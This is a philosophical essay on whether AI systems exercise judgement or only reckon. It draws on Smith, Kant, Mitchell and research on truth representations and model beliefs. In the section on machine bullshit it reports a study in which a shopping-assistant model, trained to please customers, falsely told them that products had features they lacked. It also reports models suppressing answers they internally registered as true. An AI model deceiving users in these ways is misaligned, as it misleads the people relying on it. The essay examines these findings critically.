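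1. A system judges only if it can tell the world from its own representation of the world, and gives way to the world when the two disagree.
2. It must also care about the difference, so that being wrong matters to it.
3. AI systems do neither. Their representations matter to the people who use them, but nothing matters to the systems.
4. AI systems therefore reckon but do not judge.

Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, a review of the book, quotes one of Smith's examples. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the computer carries out the command, so the file goes to the wrong stick. Smith's point is that the computer cannot distinguish the particular stick the user meant from whatever is in the slot.

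A person might miss the swap too, as most participants did in the choice-blindness experiments. But once someone told them, they could understand that there had been two photographs and that they had praised the wrong one. If someone told a current AI agent about the swap, it could also look for the right stick and copy the file again. That would show some ability to tell the world from a description of it, but not whether the agent would mind having given a private file to a stranger.

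Smith thinks that reasoning well already involves caring, which he treats as a commitment to getting things right rather than a feeling that people add to reason. His argument is hard to test because he gives no procedure for detecting this commitment. Lucy Keer, who reviewed Smith's book, could not tell whether parts of it described a specific mechanism or left room for a future theory.

### Kant on applying rules

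Smith thinks early AI programs failed because they followed explicit rules about well-defined objects, and the world is not neatly divided into such objects. For example, whether a rock off the coast counts as an island depends on how much detail one includes. Neural networks do better because they find patterns in that detail without starting from ready-made categories.

Immanuel Kant pointed out a related limit of rules in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains, he defined the power of judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. He argued that further rules could not replace this ability.

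Suppose a hospital has a rule to delay antiretroviral drugs in patients with cryptococcal meningitis. A doctor still has to recognise which patients have it. The hospital can add a rule about which test results establish this, but the doctor must then decide whether that rule covers a sample that spent the night in a warm van. Someone has to apply each new rule, so at some point the doctor must apply a rule without a further rule for how to do so. Kant concluded that people can practise judgement but cannot learn it from instructions, and that a physician or a judge may know excellent rules and still misapply them.

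This argument is strong against a program that does everything by looking up explicit rules, but much weaker against a neural network, which learns from examples. Kant himself thought that examples sharpen people's judgement. A network does follow fixed rules for adding and multiplying numbers, but these are not instructions for recognising meningitis. The cells in a doctor's brain also obey physical laws, and nobody concludes from this that the doctor is not judging.

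Kant's point helps describe the models that Katz and Zamir tested, which were bad at recognising when a case called for an exception to a rule.

### How many human decisions meet the standard?

Smith's standard is an ideal, and he admits that people often fall short of it. He finds some comfort in complaints about the state of public debate, because they show that people still recognise the norms it violates. But recognising a norm prevents few mistakes if people then ignore it. The human capacity for judgement does not by itself make a careless radiologist safer than a good program, so a hospital choosing between a person and a program to read X-rays needs to know how often each is wrong and how much harm the errors do.

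Nobody has counted how many human decisions would meet Smith's standard for judgement. Peter LoDuca signed the filing in Mata v. Avianca without looking up any of the cases. Some participants in Wu's experiment defended choices they had not made. Judge Norton, who warns lawyers that they may regret a ruling the law compels her to make, comes much closer to that standard. Many routine decisions, such as whether an invoice matches an order, hardly call for ethical commitment, and Smith gives no clear test for telling them apart from decisions that do.

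Smith's best reply is that LoDuca could have done better. Judge Castel penalised him because LoDuca had a duty to check and was able to, whereas penalising ChatGPT would make no sense. This is a good reason to keep a person answerable for court filings, though it doesn't guarantee that the person will check them carefully.

Another worry is that people redefine intelligence whenever machines catch up. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, feats of mental arithmetic counted as signs of genius, but they lost this status once machines could do them. In the 1920s, fourteen experts named abstract thinking, problem solving, adapting to new situations and learning as marks of intelligence, and current AI can do all of these to some extent. Smith's standard could be another such redefinition. In his defence, long before there were computers, people said that those who were clever but careless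 lacked judgement.

Not every philosopher thinks good decisions require this kind of commitment. Thomas Hobbes called reason "nothing but reckoning". A utilitarian, who thinks the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, could accept a correct answer from a machine that cared about nothing.

### Mitchell on present chatbots

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a friend of Smith's for more than 30 years, applies his distinction between reckoning and judgement to current AI systems in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. She counts their success in mathematics competitions, their code and their fluent conversation as reckoning. Smith wrote in 2019 that nobody had begun to work out how to build judgement, and she thinks this is still true.

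She argues, in part, that AI can't reliably deal with anything too far from its training. She illustrates this with a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to show everything in the whole wide world. After visiting rooms such as the Carrot Room, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Her claim is about performance, and the evidence is mixed. Bots have matched professional forecasters on questions about future events, but the leading models still fell short of Epoch's standard for its staff, especially on open-ended tasks.

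Mitchell also believes that chatbots have no self for which anything could be at stake, although they can talk about their beliefs and desires. Forecasting scores are irrelevant to this, because a chatbot could predict every election correctly without caring who won. A human forecaster might not care who won either, but would probably care about their own score.

Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that require judgement. He also feared that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect little else of one another. Mitchell shares both fears, which could come true even if Smith was wrong about what machines can eventually do.

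### Text as a walk through words

Walter Quattrociocchi, who worked on the experiment with news outlets, reaches a similar conclusion with Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe how a model produces text as a random walk on a graph, meaning a set of points joined by links. The points are tokens, each link has a probability, and an answer is a path through the graph. Temperature changes how often the walk takes an unlikely link but adds no information about which paths are true. They conclude that nothing inside the system separates true continuations from false ones, and that it normally operates by invention.

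This description leaves out how the model arrives at the probabilities. They depend on the whole text so far, as Quattrociocchi and his co-authors recognise, so a complete map would need a separate point for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts a thousand tokens long has about 4,700 digits. No model could store the links between them, so the network has to compute the probabilities for each text as it arises. That computation may be sensitive to truth, even though drawing a token at random is not.

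Researchers have found signs that language models represent whether a statement is true. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) summarises a study by Burns and colleagues, who looked for a direction in models' internal states that separates true statements from false ones. They used no truth labels, relying instead on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The models represented whether a statement was true even when they gave the wrong answer. Marks and Tegmark later found such directions in several families of models, and the directions carried over from one subject to another.

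These signals do not always affect what a model writes. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a classifier reading the internal state of a small model, Minerva-7B, distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. Removing the direction that the classifier used led the model to give a true answer it had suppressed in none of 25 cases, compared with 11 when the researchers removed the direction for the false answer instead. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), steering Llama 8B along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made it more truthful, but steering it along the general direction made it less truthful.

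The claim that nothing inside a model separates true from false is therefore too strong. It is more defensible to say that the signals are incomplete and often fail to control the answer, which is also true of the features for known names. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors could reasonably reply that the signals only track what people usually write, because the true statements in most tests are also the common ones. But a doctor who learned the wrong drug target from a misprinted textbook would also take it for the truth, and would still be distinguishing what seems true from what seems false.

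### Which of the seven fault lines remain?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that models differ from people at every one. They call these differences fault lines.

| Fault line | What people have | What models have, on this view |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perception, a body and a social world | Text |
| Parsing | Recognition of objects, people and intentions | Tokens |
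| Experience | Memories of events, and an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology | Statistical associations |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | No aims of their own |
| Causality | Models of what causes what | Correlations |
| Metacognition | A sense of doubt and the ability to withhold judgement | Forced answers |
| Value | Commitments and real stakes | Probable words |

They do not think newer techniques remove these differences. In their view, search and other tools make a model more convincing but no better able to know things. Images reach the network only as lists of numbers, and training on human preferences adjusts its tendencies without giving it goals.

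The claim about metacognition is the easiest to reject. A model has to produce tokens, but those tokens can be "I don't know", and the small GPT-5 model mostly declined to answer SimpleQA questions that it would have got wrong. It had some sense of its limits, though an unreliable one.

The comparison of parsing is unfair because it compares the first step of a model's processing with the end result of a person's. A person's retina does not recognise intentions either. A tokeniser may split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist", as in the paper's example, but later layers can put the word back together.

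The evidence on causality is less one-sided than the paper suggests. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compared models' yes-or-no answers about which of two things causes the other with what a classifier could read in the network. It found that the models could encode the direction of cause and effect without expressing it in their answers. Tools can also provide causal evidence that text alone cannot, since an agent can change one setting in a program and run it again. GPT-6 Astra could have done this at Epoch, so it was not limited to correlations, but it misused the evidence by mistaking the effect of its own setting for a fact about other models.

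The objections about grounding and experience still hold in part. A model that examines a photograph or reads an error message no longer depends on text written by people, and the error message can show that the model was wrong. But the model still has no body. It can keep notes of its earlier work, though reading notes differs from remembering an event one lived through. Judgement may not always need such memories, since most of the patients with severe amnesia could still say that they did not know who Princess Lolita was.

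The fault lines of motivation and value are much harder to dismiss. Together they amount to Smith's requirement that being right must matter to the system. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say that a model's computation serves to reduce prediction errors, which is true of pretraining. Later training can reward answers that a program has checked, which makes correct answers more likely even if people rarely write them. The output then depends more on the facts. But a reward that changes a network's weights is not necessarily something the model wants, and a chatbot does not put a career at risk when it recommends the wrong dose.

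*Epistemological Fault Lines* also argues that when a chatbot gives a finished answer, the user may skip the work of weighing evidence, even if the answer is correct. This argument does not depend on what models lack. People also skip that work when they take a doctor's advice, but the doctor has weighed the evidence and is accountable for the advice.

### Is ChatGPT's output bullshit?

Other philosophers make the charge of indifference more bluntly. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar misrepresents the facts or their own beliefs, while a bullshitter may do neither but misrepresents their purpose. For example, a student who has not done the reading may talk just to sound well informed. In a 2024 paper, also called *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied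 the word to everything ChatGPT writes, including its true statements.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" calls speech "soft" bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey the truth. If it has some, they come from its function of producing text that looks like a person's, so it is still indifferent to truth. The paper is less confident that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, which would require it to intend to pass for a normal conversational partner.

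Like ChatGPT, a rock does not intend to convey the truth, but Hicks and his co-authors reply that a rock does not produce sentences that look like assertions. Their account of ChatGPT's function is more doubtful, because it fits pretraining better than later training that rewards correct answers.

In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a play is indifferent to the truth of the lines, but nobody would call that bullshit. Routledge adds that a system can track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" makes the sentence true.

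The compass comparison shows that a device can be reliable without caring about truth, so calling a chatbot's output bullshit is not by itself a reason to doubt a particular answer. The comparison does not show that models care about truth. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that a chatbot's tone encourages people to think it cares about being right, a mistake nobody makes about a compass.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, treat indifference to truth as a matter of degree. Their Bullshit Index is

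BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between how probable a model considers each statement and whether it asserts the statement. They estimate the probability from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the statements at 0.9 and 0.2 and denies the others, r is 0.14 and the index is 0.86. A model that asserted only what it considered false would also score near zero, which fits Frankfurt's view that a liar, unlike a bullshitter, pays attention to the truth.

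In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B acted as a shopping assistant. When it had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed 20.9% of the time that the product had the feature. Training it to satisfy customers immediately raised that rate to 84.5%. When it had been told that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the training raised the rate of such false claims from 11.8% to 67.9%. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it.

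If training can weaken the link between what a model registers and what it asserts, its statements were not all equally indifferent to truth before that training. The model was small, and the training aimed narrowly at pleasing customers, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current assistants show such indifference. The index also depends on the model having something like beliefs, which is disputed.

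### Whether a model can believe anything

Researchers often report that a model is, say, 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers usually mean such reports literally. Many of these researchers want to build honest models, and a model can be honest about its confidence only if it has some. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of belief but find the evidence inconclusive.

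They also doubt that the usual measurements would detect such states. Researchers ask a model how confident it is, count how often it repeats an answer, or read the probability it gives to the word "True". These methods can yield useful numbers without measuring belief. For example, a model could state sensible percentages by imitating a well-calibrated person.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do. According to interpretationism, for a system to have certain beliefs is for its actions to be predictable enough on the assumption that it is rational and has those beliefs. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and which of two conditions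 in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

The researchers assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represented the model's degree of belief about each case. For a yes-or-no decision, they used the formula

logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

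where logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)), and a and b are constants that they fitted separately for each prompt, with b above zero. A stronger belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely. If a model's answers had nothing to do with one another, a value of z inferred from some of them would not help to predict the rest. For the most capable models, it put the remaining answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The method also worked well when the researchers tested it on a subject or a type of decision that they had left out when fitting the formula.

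Weaker models were less coherent. A bet that wins 2 points if a patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease is above one in three. The same threshold applies to testing the patient if missing the disease is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was described as a bet, but the wording made little difference to the strongest models.

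The results count against the claim in *Epistemological Fault Lines* that models cannot form, hold or revise beliefs, at least if a belief is whatever makes a system's decisions fit together. In a separate test of two models, about half of the variation in the probabilities they gave for the same case depended on the reasoning they had written beforehand. A belief may therefore belong partly to a single conversation rather than entirely to the model.

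Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all this and still deny that models believe anything, since a single number, the temperature, also predicts what a thermostat does. The best reply is that the temperature predicts only whether the thermostat switches the heating on or off, whereas the number inferred for a capable model predicts its bets, votes and medical decisions, including kinds of decision that the researchers had not used to fit the formula.

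Smith could have accepted the results, because his definition of reckoning already includes behaviour that an observer can interpret as being about the world. A machine could therefore act on consistent degrees of belief and still only reckon. He would have asked whether the machine holds its estimate accountable to the patient's actual condition. Researchers could test part of this by seeing whether a model orders a second test, unprompted, when a mistake would do serious harm, and whether it revises its estimate when the result arrives. If such behaviour counts as caring, a machine could meet Smith's standard. If it does not, it is hard to say what evidence, other than resemblance to ourselves, shows that a human doctor cares.
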